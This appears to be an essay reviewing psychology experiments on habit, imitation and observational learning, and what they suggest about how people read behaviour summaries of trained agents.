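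Gershman and colleagues then asked people to imagine that the man had taken his usual route for between 5 and 100 days. When the instructions mentioned that he might have formed a habit, people thought he was more likely to miss the shortcut the more days he had taken the route, though their estimates leveled off at around one half. When the instructions did not mention habits, the number of days had no significant effect. People evidently know about habits but don't readily think of them when they watch someone find his way.

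People extrapolate from past behavior more readily in another set of experiments, which involve door knobs. A man starts a new job and learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turn clockwise and 41 if they turn counterclockwise, so in the second case people leaned toward predicting that he would turn the knob the wrong way.

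Haste and distraction increased this tendency. When the man was used to turning knobs counterclockwise, the average was 33 if he was late and acted at once, and 64 if he hesitated first. People also expected more mistakes when he was preoccupied with a meeting. The researchers suggest several reasons why the results differed from those of the shortcut experiment. People may associate navigation with planning, they may think habits govern short actions more than long ones, or the story about the door may have drawn their attention to habit.

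This could affect how people read summaries, because agents learn in different ways. An agent that plans afresh in each state will take a new shortcut if it knows about it, while one that has learned a fixed response to each state may keep to the old route. Viewers of a summary see the same examples in both cases, and most people in the shortcut experiment would have been wrong about the second agent. A sentence about how the agent was trained might help more than another example, but these experiments concern human agents and don't test whether people attribute habits to a program or expect haste to affect it.

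### From simple choices to summaries

The slot-machine task resembles a behavior summary in that participants see what someone does without seeing the reward, and have to extrapolate. But they choose for themselves and are paid for their choices, while the viewer of a summary predicts what the agent will do. Choosing for oneself and predicting the partner's choice give the same answer in the task only because the partner wants the same token and never makes a mistake. A viewer looking for an agent's weaknesses also has to predict its mistakes.

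Copying someone can also serve purposes that prediction does not. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds copied both the necessary and unnecessary actions of an adult, while chimpanzees skipped the unnecessary ones when they could see how the object worked. But even infants don't always copy. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead. They copied her if her hands had been free, but used their hands if hers had been under a blanket. These studies show how people decide what to do themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they expect an agent to do.

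Both strategies are also much simpler with slot machines. There are only three possible goals, everything that matters is visible, and nobody has to plan more than one step. Someone who copies just picks the same machine, without judging similarity. The viewer of the HIV summary had to decide which patients were alike, and that choice alone could reverse a prediction. Copying the latest action also has no clear equivalent on a page where all the examples remain visible and their order may mean nothing.

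In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang praise the study by Charpentier and colleagues but question whether its models would apply outside that experiment. They warn that tightly controlled tasks can lead researchers to models that are too simple for real situations.

People copy more when a goal is hard to infer or act on, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to summaries. It makes difficulty a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity for why most people relied on similarity in the HIV task, though the psychological experiments did not use summaries or vary familiarity.

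If difficulty is the reason, a summary that makes the goal clearer may increase the share of viewers who infer a reward. Suppose that 30% of viewers infer a reward whichever summary they see. Based on the simulated accuracies for the colored board, the expected accuracy is then 0.50 for the similarity summary and 0.44 for the reward-inference summary. But if the reward-inference summary raises that share to 40%, its expected accuracy rises to 0.51, slightly above that of the similarity summary. The 2019 study was too small to show whether a summary can raise the share.
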